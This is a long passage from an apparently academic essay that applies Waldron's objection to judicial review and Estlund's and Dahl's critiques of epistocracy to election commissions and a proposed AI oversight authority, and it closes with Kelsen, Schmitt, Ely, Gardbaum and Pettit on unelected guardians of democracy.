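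Loughlin's main historical evidence is American. After the Civil War, the Supreme Court issued restrictive rulings that undermined Congress's attempt to secure equal citizenship for black Americans. When the court began to dismantle segregation decades later, it was partly undoing a system it had authorised. Wegman (2026), in *Sorry, Justices — the Constitution Doesn’t Belong to You*, reports that a new history by the Harvard law professors Daphna Renan and Nikolas Bowie also describes a court broadly hostile to the expansion of democracy. This record is good evidence against the assumption that courts side with the excluded. It is a weaker argument for legislatures, because Loughlin also blames the elected branches for failing to enforce the settlement after the war.

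Loughlin's suggestion that discontent with constitutionalism helps explain recent populism is more speculative. Jack Balkin doubted the connection in *Constitutional Ideology* (2023), his review of the book on Balkinization.

Loughlin has also criticised Tushnet and Bugarič's attempt to save constitutionalism by defining it thinly. The dispute began with their earlier book, *Power to the People*. In a piece of the same title, Tushnet and Bugarič (2022) responded to a first round of reviews on the blog Balkinization. Loughlin returned to the argument there in September 2026 with *Discontent with Constitutionalism and Its Discontents*. He wrote that the book never clearly defined populism or constitutionalism, and so could not show whether they conflict. Tushnet and Bugarič meant their "thin" definition as a common minimum, but he found it as contentious as the thicker ones.

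Election commissions illustrate his point. Almost everyone who wants a minimal constitution would include honest elections in it, but they may still disagree about whether honest elections require a body that can exclude candidates, and if so on what grounds. O'Cinneide observes in *Letting Go of Faith in Constitutionalism*, part of the same discussion, that constitutional controls in many democracies are failing or becoming the subject of bitter political conflict. A thin constitution with a powerful election commission could become the subject of such conflict as easily as a thick one.

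In his essay on Loughlin, Tushnet also explains why the objection applies beyond courts. He asks how a people can govern itself if a majority cannot get the policies it wants, even after careful deliberation, without an extraordinary effort such as a constitutional amendment. The difficulty comes from entrenchment, of which judicial review is only the most visible form, so it arises for any body that can hold a current majority to an entrenched rule.

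### A commission disqualifies a candidate

Suppose a constitution bars from office anyone who has "incited violence against the constitutional order". A presidential candidate polling at 40 per cent once gave an angry speech a few days before a riot. Although nobody has filed a complaint, the election commission opens an inquiry, gathers evidence and, five weeks before the election, votes four to three to keep her off the ballot.

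A voter who supports her can ask the commission both of Waldron's questions, why these seven people should decide and why four of them should outweigh three. The commissioners can answer that parliament appointed them, perhaps with the opposition's agreement. But Waldron finds such indirect credentials inadequate in judges, and they are no better in commissioners. Commissioners also represent nobody, so they have no more claim than judges to settle the matter fairly by majority vote.

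In one respect, a voter loses more when the commission wrongly excludes a leading candidate than when a court strikes down a law. Elected politicians can claim the right to decide because all citizens had an equal part in choosing them. After a wrongful exclusion, that claim is much less convincing to the candidate's supporters, and this remains true for every decision the winner makes in office. The exclusion may also be final in practice even if the law allows an appeal, because a judge who rules in the candidate's favour a month after the election can do little for her voters short of annulling the result.

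Other parts of Waldron's argument do not apply here. He defends laws that an elected legislature has passed, and he accepts that courts may make officials obey the law. The candidate could therefore sue the commission without violating his principles. *Democracy and Judicial Review*, a reply to Waldron, goes further and treats such lawsuits as democratic in themselves, because they let individuals assert their rights against government much as they do against one another.

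Waldron also thinks a majority should not vote on the fate of particular people. If an overcrowded lifeboat has to lose a passenger, he writes, the passengers should not vote on whom to throw overboard, though they may vote on a rule such as drawing straws. He credits the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin with persuading him of this. By the same reasoning, parliament should make a general rule about eligibility and let someone else apply it, rather than vote on whether a particular candidate may stand.

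The objection then applies to the commission more strongly the more the rule leaves open. If the minimum age for a president is 35 and the candidate is 33, the commissioners settle no disagreement about justice. But to apply a ban on people who "incited violence", they have to decide whether she must have intended the riot and how directly her words must have led to it. Those are disputes about the limits of political speech, which Waldron wants legislatures to settle. He saw a similar problem with judges who review officials' decisions under old or vague statutes. He admitted that extending his argument to these judges might look like "an attractive application" of it or like a reduction to absurdity.

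Many oversight bodies cannot make final decisions. An auditor may publish a critical report, and Alberta's boundaries commission can only recommend maps. Their work resembles weak judicial review, which leaves elected politicians free to disagree, and Waldron's case against final decisions by judges does not apply to it. But a formally weak power can be strong in practice. Canadian legislatures may pass laws "notwithstanding" most of the rights in the country's charter, yet Waldron still classes Canada's system as strong review because they rarely do so. Using the clause makes a legislature look as if it is overriding rights, even when it only disagrees with the judges about what those rights mean. A government may be just as reluctant to reject an election commission's "advice" that a candidate is a danger to democracy, and if it never does, the commission effectively makes the decision.

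The objection is stronger against the commission than against Waldron's courts because the commission can act on its own initiative. The commissioners chose to investigate this candidate, and they could have ignored a similar speech by her rival. Even if they read the rule correctly, her supporters can ask why they applied it only to her. A court that reviews the decision may not be able to answer, because it sees only the case the commission pursued.

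### Whether legislators can judge their own cause

Defenders of guarantor institutions reply that Waldron's assumptions fail where these bodies matter most. If a governing majority can postpone an election or bar its rivals, the democratic institutions are no longer in the good order he assumes. His argument even seems to depend on some guarantor, since a legislature's authority comes from fair elections and somebody has to run them. John Hart Ely based his defence of judicial review on a similar concern for the democratic process.

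Waldron thinks legislatures can often repair their own electoral systems. In 1993, New Zealand's parliament passed laws to replace first-past-the-post voting with proportional representation, although the change threatened many sitting members. This shows that self-reform is possible, but not that it is common. Waldron himself calls American redistricting "disgraceful", and he suggests that his argument may not apply to New Zealand either, because its parliament has a single chamber. Virginia's record is mixed, since its legislature approved the redistricting commission but later tried to suspend it.

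Critics often invoke the legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Waldron answers that every system has to give someone the last word, and whoever has it will judge whether their own view is acceptable. This is true of election commissions as well as parliaments, because a commission with final authority also decides how far its powers extend. But having the last word is different from having something to gain, and a legislator who draws a district boundary may lose their job if the line falls in the wrong place, while a commissioner normally does not.

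In his second answer, Waldron distinguishes the majority that votes for a decision from the majority whose rights or interests are at stake. He says there is cause for concern when they are the same people, but he thinks this is rare. For example, many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them, and opinion on affirmative action crosses racial lines.

The answer works well for those examples but badly for electoral rules. When a governing party votes on district boundaries or on whether its main rival may stand, the legislators in the majority are the ones who benefit. Their constituents may not share that interest, so their vote is a poor approximation of a vote among citizens. By Waldron's own test, a legislature's decisions about its members' hold on power need a different justification from its decisions about abortion.

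The failure of Waldron's assumptions does not by itself justify giving decisions to an unelected body. He says the institutions must still be compared, and a court as corrupt or prejudiced as the legislature offers no improvement. He also raises the possibility that legislators behave less responsibly when they know a court will correct their mistakes, though he does not claim to know how often this happens. An election commission full of government appointees could be worse than an openly partisan parliament, because it would make the same decision look impartial.

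### Who decides that democracy has failed

Political constitutionalists also reply that if Waldron's argument no longer applies when democracy stops working, somebody has to decide when that has happened. The commissioners in the example could reason that the candidate threatens democracy, that ordinary politics therefore cannot deal with her, and that they must act. Their own finding would then remove the main objection to their power. The danger is real, since Thailand's Constitutional Court has dissolved popular parties in the name of protecting the constitutional order. Nicola's *Constitutionalism and the Discontents of Judicial Power* draws attention to a related paradox in Tushnet and Bugarič's 2026 book, that an attempt to constrain power in the name of freedom may expand it.

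Khaitan's definition partly answers this rejoinder. Whether a rule is non-self-enforcing depends on who has the motive and ability to break it, which constitution-makers can often judge in advance. They can give districting to a commission because legislators always have a stake in it, without asking the commission to decide whether this year's legislature has become undemocratic. The rejoinder is much stronger against an open-ended duty to defend democracy, because the guardian must then decide whether there is an emergency that justifies its own intervention.

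Some political constitutionalists would let the candidate stand and let voters judge the speech. That is reasonable for a disputed speech, but it would defeat the purpose of a term limit, which is meant to stop a president whom voters might well re-elect. Somebody has to enforce such limits, and critics of judicial power have often been vague about who. Popular constitutionalists, for example, challenge the US Supreme Court's authority over the constitution. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Donnelly on Popular Constitutionalism in a Populist Age* (2026), legal scholar Thomas Donnelly thinks they are still open to the old charge that they have not explained how their theory would work in practice.

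A parliament that takes Waldron seriously could narrow the commission's discretion by disqualifying only people convicted of a listed offence. The commissioners would then check a court record instead of interpreting a speech. But this moves the danger to the prosecutors, who may answer to the government the candidate is trying to defeat.

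## The epistocracy objection: expertise in AI gives no right to rule

Waldron doubted that judges answer moral questions better than legislators do. Supporters of an AI oversight branch can claim a clearer advantage for its staff. Whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon is partly a technical question, and a few specialists understand it far better than most voters or politicians. If their knowledge gave them a right to decide, the result would be epistocracy, a system in which knowing more entitles people to more political power. Critics of epistocracy can accept that the specialists know more and still ask why that should put them in charge.

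### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato proposed in the *Republic* that guardians trained in philosophy should rule the city. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons policy was the best modern case for this idea, since few policies are as complex and none could harm more people. In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) argued that guardianship fails even in that case.

A guardian would have to understand what is right, know how to bring it about, and care more about the public good than about their own. Dahl saw no reason to think that weapons specialists had any special moral ability. Their training does not equip them to judge how much risk of nuclear war a country may run to deter an enemy, or when surrender would be better than fighting on.

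He also thought their technical judgement was less reliable than it looked, because it rested on untested assumptions about how the world works. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre for North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

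In discussing the guardians' motives, Dahl distinguished between delegating authority and giving it away. Officials may abuse delegated authority, but the people can take it back. True guardians would hold power permanently, and the public's only remedy would be revolution. He concluded that a democracy can employ many experts but should govern them.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's arguments because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Dahl could concede this and still hold, as he did, that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite. The philosopher David Estlund has built a fuller argument around a similar difficulty.

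### Estlund's expert/boss fallacy

Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of those answers than others.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his argument, points out that many democrats instead deny the first or second. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of a friend who spends impulsively. You may be a much better investor, but that doesn't entitle you to manage your friend's money.

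An epistocrat therefore needs a further premise that connects knowledge with authority. If that premise were simply that whoever knows best may rule, the Catholic Church's right to govern everyone would depend only on whether Catholicism is true. Estlund proposes instead that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which include many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. He doubts that any claim to superior political wisdom could pass this test.

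Any educated group may share hidden biases. In the past, American college graduates were overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian. A statistician can correct for those traits now that people know to look for them, but educated people may share other traits that nobody has thought to check. Estlund claims only that a citizen could reasonably suspect that such biases outweigh the benefits of education, and that this suspicion is enough to make the group's claim to rule unacceptable to some qualified people.

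This requirement is very demanding, and Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, concedes that he offers little positive argument for it and no general account of who counts as qualified. The lack of such an account matters for AI because some people think catastrophic AI risk is science fiction, and others think almost any risk is worth taking for the medical benefits. If experts could declare both groups unqualified, the requirement would hardly restrain them. Still, rejecting the requirement removes only one proposed account of how knowledge could justify authority, and experts would have to supply another.

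### Brennan's defence of epistocracy

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks Estlund has made the epistocrat's task look too hard. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues that the state would wrong a defendant by enforcing a guilty verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, relied on a conspiracy theory, or convicted him because he is a Muslim, even if he was guilty. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, under which nobody may impose a high-stakes decision on others by force unless competent people made it in a competent way. Voters impose such decisions too, so he would require them to pass an exam.

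Brennan's argument replaces Estlund's third claim with a weaker one, that ignorance or moral unreasonableness can justify denying someone power. He accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement and grants, for the sake of argument, that a voting exam would violate it. He replies that a voting age of 18 also violates it, since it excludes some very capable teenagers, and most people consider that a minor injustice. He thinks rule by incompetent voters is worse. He admits that a governing party might capture the exam and use it against its opponents, so he suggests trying it first in one American state.

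A Cato Institute review of Brennan's later book describes another of his options, an "epistocratic council" that could veto any democratic decision. An AI oversight branch with a final veto would be a specialised version of that council.

Brennan is right that people exposed to a catastrophic risk have a strong complaint if the legislators who approved it never understood the evidence. But his own analogy with juries suggests a limited remedy. When an appeal court finds that jurors ignored the evidence, it can order a new trial before other jurors, but it does not ask the forensic scientist to decide the case. Similarly, an AI authority could send a careless decision back to the legislature without taking over the decision itself. Brennan also applies his principle to each decision separately, so an expert body's good record would not excuse an incompetent ruling.

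### Approving a model that might cause a catastrophe

Suppose a company asks an AI authority for permission to release a new model. The authority's scientists estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will use the model within a year in an attack that kills a million people. They also expect the model to speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives in that year. The expected number of deaths is 100 (a million divided by 10,000), so release seems to save 200 lives on balance.

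However, the scientists can only place the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. At the top of that range, the expected number of deaths is 1,000. The harms and benefits balance at a chance of 3 in 10,000, which is well within the range.

Several parts of this decision are factual. The scientists need to know what the model can do, how easily users can get round its safeguards, how many people would attempt an attack, and how much help those people could already get elsewhere. Specialists can test some of this directly. But no attack of this kind has ever happened, so the final probability also depends on judgements about human behaviour, and a police officer or a historian may be as useful in making those as a computer scientist.

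People could still disagree about other parts of the decision even if they all agreed on the probability. No realistic benefit would persuade some people to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million lives, because nobody could undo the loss. Others would simply compare expected deaths. People abroad might bear much of the danger without a vote or early access to the new medicines, while the company's shareholders would collect the profits. Nobody can judge whether that distribution is fair just from knowing how the model works.

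Dahl used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to make a similar point, that people can know every probability and still have no uniquely correct answer to find. Participants were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first programme, but when the researchers described the same outcomes differently, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

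Dahl was right that no expert can say, as an expert, whether a risk is worth taking. But he went too far in claiming that experts' greater competence shrinks to nothing when uncertainty and trade-offs combine. Experts can still tell us that a risk is closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 10, which is useful to know.

The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. A strict safety test will hold back some harmless models and a lenient one will let some dangerous models through, so whoever sets the pass mark has to decide which mistake is worse. Stone and Mittelstadt count acceptable levels of risk among the questions on which reasonable people disagree. The authority's scientists would also have to choose whether to report the middle or the top of their range, and in this example that choice determines whether the model appears to do more good than harm.

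### Where AI experts come from

Estlund's worry about hidden biases is unusually concrete in AI, because many of the people who know most about advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British equivalent. Even research on democratic control has company ties. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025), which proposes ways to transfer decisions from companies to the public, has two Meta employees among its 14 authors.

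This does not show that these people favour their current or former employers. Some researchers leave companies because they think the work is dangerous, and they may have the opposite bias. Dahl quoted the mathematician John Kemeny, who chaired the inquiry into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kemeny said he had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs were almost religious and who stated small possibilities as certainties. An AI authority staffed only by people who had spent their careers trying to prevent catastrophe would invite the same suspicion.

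Regulators also depend on companies for information. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, notes that firms may withhold a model's workings, training data and instructions as trade secrets. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

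Voluntary access can still produce useful results. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate because it wanted a secure product, but it would have much less reason to help testers whose findings might stop a profitable release.

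Dependence on companies therefore weakens an authority's claim to be reliable, even on factual questions. Unlike Estlund's unknown biases, this dependence has practical remedies, such as a legal right to inspect models, public money for independent testing, and limits on how soon former officials may take industry jobs.

### Delegation under a mandate

Defenders of an expert authority can reply that the experts would get their power from an elected legislature, which would give them a task and set their goals, and not from their expertise. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a kind of epistocratic rule, in a way that escapes Estlund's objections. On this view, citizens can choose to rely on more knowledgeable people without accepting that those people already had a right to rule.

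In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, calls expertise "necessary but not sufficient" to justify such delegation. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that if a government lacked only knowledge, a panel of experts could publish advice and leave politicians to decide. Independence is useful because politicians may sincerely promise low inflation and then break the promise before an election, whereas central bankers have a professional reputation to protect and no votes to win.

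Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven conditions for giving a task to an agency insulated from daily politics:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. The government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
4. The agency's tools should work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance.
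5. The agency will not make big choices about values or who gains and loses, or shift much political power.
6. The legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy.
7. Society can give officials enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

An AI authority does well on the third condition, because a government might promise to stop dangerous models and then relent when a rival country seems about to overtake it. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because methods for testing and controlling advanced models are immature and many outside experts work for the companies concerned.

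The first and fifth conditions depend on how legislators write the mandate. Tucker criticises the law that tells the US Securities and Exchange Commission to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, without ranking these aims. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book in The American Interest, says that delegating such a conflict "merely relocates" it. An AI authority told to promote innovation and ensure safety would have the same problem. Its members would decide how much safety to give up for innovation, with no more right to do so than anyone else.

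Tucker's treatment of financial crises suggests a better mandate. He wants politicians to choose, or at least approve, how resilient the financial system should be, and then let an agency pursue that standard. Parliament could forbid the release of any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a million deaths in a year, and tell the authority to judge each model by the top of its estimated risk range, which would rule out the model in the example. The authority's scientists would still make difficult judgements, but elected politicians would have decided how much risk was too much.

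Legislators would find it hard to check whether the authority had followed this rule. Even if it wrongly approved a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that year, the year would almost certainly pass without one, so legislators would have to examine the authority's methods instead of waiting for results. Money and Banking describes a milder version of the problem in financial supervision, where much of the evidence is confidential information about individual firms.

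A constitutional AI branch would also be harder to undo than most of the agencies Tucker discusses, since he expects elected legislators to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal an agency's regime. The more firmly a constitution entrenches the branch's powers, the closer it comes to giving authority away in Dahl's sense. One compromise would be to entrench the branch's independence but leave the risk limit to ordinary legislation. A government could then relax the limit, but only openly, by passing a law.

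### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Politicians may not want to say publicly how many deaths they would risk. Some reformers would give the question to a citizens' assembly. Its members are drawn by lot to resemble the population, and they hear from experts before they deliberate. In 2024, for example, Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen people to make recommendations on AI.

Estlund's question, "why them and not me?", has a fairly good answer when an assembly's members are chosen by lottery. Everyone had a chance of selection, and nobody claims that the winners are wiser than the losers. However, other citizens did not vote for the members and cannot remove them. The assembly can tell a legislature what a cross-section of the public thinks after careful discussion, but it has a weaker claim to bind that legislature.

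*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains a related method called deliberative polling. Researchers survey a representative sample, let its members learn about and discuss an issue, and then survey them again. The second survey shows what the public might think if it were better informed, rather than what it currently thinks. The organisers also choose the options, and the disease experiment suggests that the wording of those options could change the result.

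AI companies have already tried consulting the public. Ovadya and colleagues rank such processes from level 0, where the company or government decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult the public. In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. It trained a research model on the results and later used one of the clauses to train a released model. Ovadya and colleagues place this process at level 1, where the results inform the company's decisions, and make results binding only from level 3. They warn against moving up the scale before a process is good enough, because that could commit everyone to a badly made decision.

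In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) recommend combining public and expert judgement. For instance, the public might identify the considerations that matter, and experts might add any that it missed. They also warn democrats against attacking a caricature of epistocracy. Experts may be biased, but a critic has to estimate how badly and show that a public process avoids the same fault. An assembly that hears only from AI companies' scientists could reproduce their assumptions and give those assumptions more popular authority.

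### Public support for expert rule

Many people like the idea of expert government more than its philosophical critics do. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked 41,953 people in 38 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. In the median country, 49 per cent called it a good way to govern. When Pew surveyed 30,861 people in 24 countries in 2023, the median was 58 per cent. The surveys covered different sets of countries, so these figures do not show that support grew by nine points.

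These respondents were not rejecting democracy. In the 2023 survey, a median of 77 per cent also approved of representative democracy, and 70 per cent approved of citizens voting directly on major issues. Pew asked about each system separately, so people could endorse all three, and many evidently did. They may want elected governments to rely more on experts, or they may be dissatisfied with their politicians. Neither survey included questions about AI.

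The figures measure only perceived legitimacy, but they do count against a prediction that voters will reject an authority merely because experts run it.

### Which powers survive the objection

Estlund's objection has little force against an authority that tests models, publishes its findings and advises legislators, because none of these activities makes it anyone's boss. Forcing a company to open its models for inspection is coercive, but the authority can cite a law that gives it this power for a defined purpose. It could also enforce a risk limit set by elected politicians, if it explains its methods and others can challenge them.

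A power to suspend a release or a government project until the legislature votes again is also defensible. It gives elected politicians time to consider the evidence, as Brennan's competence principle requires, and leaves the decision with them. If they understand the danger and accept it, the authority's scientists may think them reckless, but knowing more does not by itself entitle the scientists to stop them. The objection therefore defeats both a final veto that rests only on expertise and a mandate that lets experts choose the acceptable level of risk for everyone else. A defender of either power would need a different argument, for example that the government was trying to use AI to escape future elections.

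Emergencies are harder, because a legislature may have no time to vote. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* asks whether any democratic process can control nuclear weapons, which could kill millions of people within minutes. For agencies, Tucker argues that the law should settle in advance who may extend their powers in a disaster, and that officials should try to consult elected representatives before using existing powers in unforeseen ways. On the same terms, an AI authority could have the power to shut down a dangerous system immediately, if the shutdown lapsed after a few days unless elected politicians renewed it.

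## The case that unelected guardians protect democracy

Defenders of unelected guardians argue that people in power will be tempted to excuse their own breaches of the rules that let voters remove them, so someone else has to enforce those rules. A guardian can claim authority on this basis without claiming to know better than voters. Two jurists debated this argument in the last years of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that lasted from 1919 to 1933.

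### Kelsen and Schmitt

Hans Kelsen helped draft Austria's constitution after the First World War, including its provision for a court that could strike down statutes. Kelsen (1929), in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, described law as a series of levels. A bailiff carries out a judgment, the judgment applies a statute, and the statute applies the constitution, which sets out how parliament must legislate and sometimes what its laws may contain. A parliament can therefore break the law just as a tax inspector can. Kelsen argued that if nobody can annul an unconstitutional statute, the constitution is legally little more than "a non-binding wish", because parliament may in effect legislate in the prescribed way or in almost any other.

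Kelsen thought it "politically naïve" to expect a parliament to annul its own statutes, because legislators see themselves as free to make law rather than bound by it. Jurists in constitutional monarchies had made a similar mistake by letting the king certify that a law had been properly made, although he was the person most in need of control. In a 1931 reply to Carl Schmitt, Kelsen wrote that nobody is less suited to guarding the limits on a power than whoever holds it, since the holder has the best opportunity to break them.

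Kelsen also had a democratic reason for wanting a court. Constitutional amendments usually require more than a simple majority, which gives the minority a say in the most basic questions. A government that uses an ordinary statute to make a change that requires an amendment takes that say away. Kelsen therefore wanted a minority in parliament to be able to challenge a statute in court. He also suggested an office close to a modern guarantor institution, a "constitutional advocate" independent of government and parliament who would bring such cases on his own initiative.

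Kelsen defended majority rule because it leaves the fewest people living under laws they oppose, but a supermajority requirement lets a minority keep a law in force that most people oppose. *Kelsen's Argument for Constitutional Review* (2026) argues that outvoted citizens have good reason to accept a law if they have a real prospect of joining a later majority that could repeal it, and that a governing party destroys this prospect when it rigs the next election. On this reading, Kelsen's argument supports a court that protects free speech, fair elections and the other conditions for a change of government, but not one that protects, say, a constitutional ceiling on taxes.

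Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, rejected the idea of a constitutional court. In *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Vinx presents Schmitt's objection as a dilemma. If a statute plainly violates the constitution, any ordinary court can refuse to apply it, so no special guardian is necessary. If there is reasonable disagreement about whether the statute violates the constitution, a court that settles the question makes a political decision that belongs to the people.

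The second half of the dilemma is close to Waldron's argument, but Schmitt did not want parliament to decide either. He thought parties had turned it into a battleground for sectional interests. His guardian was the president, whom the whole people elected. In his review *Carl Schmitt, The Guardian of the Constitution*, Schmitt's Marxist contemporary Korsch (1932) describes this president as a "neutral power" above the parties, an idea Schmitt took from the French liberal Benjamin Constant.

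The president did not stay neutral for long. In July 1932 Paul von Hindenburg replaced the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, by emergency decree, and Schmitt helped to defend the decree in court. Vinx uses this episode to introduce the two men's writings in *The Guardian of the Constitution*. The following January Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor, and within a month Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. Vinx thinks Schmitt's plan was also flawed in principle, because it lets the president set individual rights aside to protect the political order as a whole, and so replaces a possible tyranny of parliament with a possible tyranny of the president.

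A constitutional reform ended the terms of the judges on Kelsen's own court in 1930, including his, and in 1933 an authoritarian Austrian government disabled the court by decree. Sceptics conclude that guardians are futile, because a country with a democratic culture does not need them and a country without one will ignore them. *Kelsen's Argument for Constitutional Review* replies that this is an empirical claim that the sceptics have to prove. They do have to prove it, but defenders also have to show that guardians work, because they are asking for a transfer of power.

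### Parties and conflicts of interest

The framers of the American constitution hoped to do without a separate guardian. In 1788 James Madison argued that each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others, so that ambition would counteract ambition. This arrangement works if legislators care about the legislature's power.

Organised parties changed what legislators care about. In *Institutions for Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, Tushnet (2021) draws on work by the American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, who argued that the real separation in modern government is between parties rather than branches. When one party controls both the legislature and the executive, its legislators share the president's aims and expect to suffer at the polls if he is disgraced. The opposition has a strong motive to investigate him but lacks the votes.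 Parliamentary systems almost always have this problem.

Party loyalty thus creates the conflict of interest that Tushnet sees in governing parties. In *The New Fourth Branch*, Tushnet (2021) concludes that where parties govern, the traditional three branches may not be enough to preserve constitutional democracy. He draws partly on Kelsen's ideas but extends the theory from courts to electoral commissions, anti-corruption agencies and auditors.

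The argument supports excluding certain people from a decision more strongly than it supports giving that decision to guardians. Guardians can also have conflicts of interest, as when a commissioner hopes for a job from the next government. Tushnet (2018), in *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, warns that such conflicts may lead these bodies to undermine the constitution. The bodies may also become so independent that they influence political outcomes more than they should, or so absorbed in professional concerns, such as accounting conventions, that they lose sight of their purpose.

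### Ely's representation reinforcement

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should leave most policy to elected politicians and intervene only when the democratic process cannot be trusted. Gardbaum (2020), in *Comparative Political Process Theory*, summarises the two situations Ely had in mind. In the first, people in office stop voters from replacing them, for example by silencing critics or suppressing votes. In the second, a majority repeatedly disadvantages a minority out of hostility or prejudice, so that the minority has no chance of winning allies.

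Alabama in the early 1960s shows the first problem. Its legislature had not redrawn its districts since 1901, although people had moved to the cities, and the largest state senate district had about 41 times the population of the smallest. Legislators from the small districts did not want to abolish their own seats, and the unequal districts kept city voters from outvoting them. In 1964 the US Supreme Court required states to draw districts of roughly equal population. Unelected judges had overruled an elected legislature, but their decision gave most voters more power.

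Ely compared this role to antitrust law, under which a competition authority breaks up a cartel without setting the price of bread. His approach, which he called representation reinforcement, restrains judges as well as politicians. He dismissed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion, as "not constitutional law".

*Judicial Review in Troubled Times* (Issacharoff 2019) applies similar reasoning to countries that lack the healthy democratic institutions Waldron assumes. Even economists who trust markets accept that a regulator should act against collusion, and Issacharoff looks for an equivalent in politics. One of his examples is Taiwan, where the National Assembly amended the constitution in 1999 to extend its members' terms by about two years, and the constitutional court struck the amendment down. It is hard to think of a reasonable disagreement about justice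 that would have entitled the assembly to cancel its own election.

Issacharoff also resists defining democratic failure too broadly. Luís Roberto Barroso, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, has argued that special interests capture legislatures all the time, and he defends courts that enforce social rights politicians neglect. But if ordinary lobbying counts as a failure of democracy, a guardian is allowed to correct almost anything.

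### Gardbaum's wider list of failures

Ely wrote only about courts in the United States. Gardbaum thinks Ely's central insight applies much more widely. He also adds failures that Ely did not discuss, in which legislatures stop holding the executive to account or governments take over institutions meant to be independent of them.

South Africa's governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), attempted something like the second in 2008. The Scorpions, a specialist anti-corruption unit, had raided Jacob Zuma's properties as part of an investigation. Soon after Zuma became the ANC's leader, the party moved to disband the unit and give its work to a new one in the police, which answered to a minister. Neither of Ely's categories quite fits, because nobody lost the right to vote or speak, but voters cannot punish their leaders for corruption they never learn about.

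In 2011 the Constitutional Court held, by five votes to four, that the state must have an independent corruption-fighting unit and that the one replacing the Scorpions was not independent enough. Parliament had to amend the law on the new unit, but the Scorpions never returned. The constitution does not mention such a unit. The majority inferred the duty to have one, partly from the threat that corruption poses to democracy, and a critic could fairly ask what else judges might infer this way.

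The British case of 2019 involved a smaller step. Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for about five weeks as the deadline for leaving the European Union approached. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the advice was unlawful because it stopped Parliament, without reasonable justification, from legislating and supervising the government. It is difficult to describe this ruling as a defeat for democracy, because the judges returned the decision about Europe to the elected body that the prime minister had tried to keep it from, and made no part of that decision themselves.

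### Pettit and Rosanvallon on impartiality

In the arguments so far, guardians are valuable because they keep elections and parliaments working. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon make the stronger claim that an unelected body can serve a democratic value directly.

Pettit belongs to the same republican tradition as Bellamy but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about institutions. He argues that elections let the people write public policy only in broad outline, so they also need to edit it by contesting particular decisions before someone with no stake in the result. In his 2004 article *Depoliticizing Democracy*, he used electoral boundaries as an example of a decision that politicians should hand to an independent commission.

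His 2012 book *On the People's Terms* adds the test that, in a well-designed system, people who lose should be able to blame "tough luck" and not a hostile will working against them. When a candidate loses by 200 votes, her supporters can accept that as bad luck if independent officials counted the ballots in front of both parties. They have much less reason to do so if the winner's brother ran the count.

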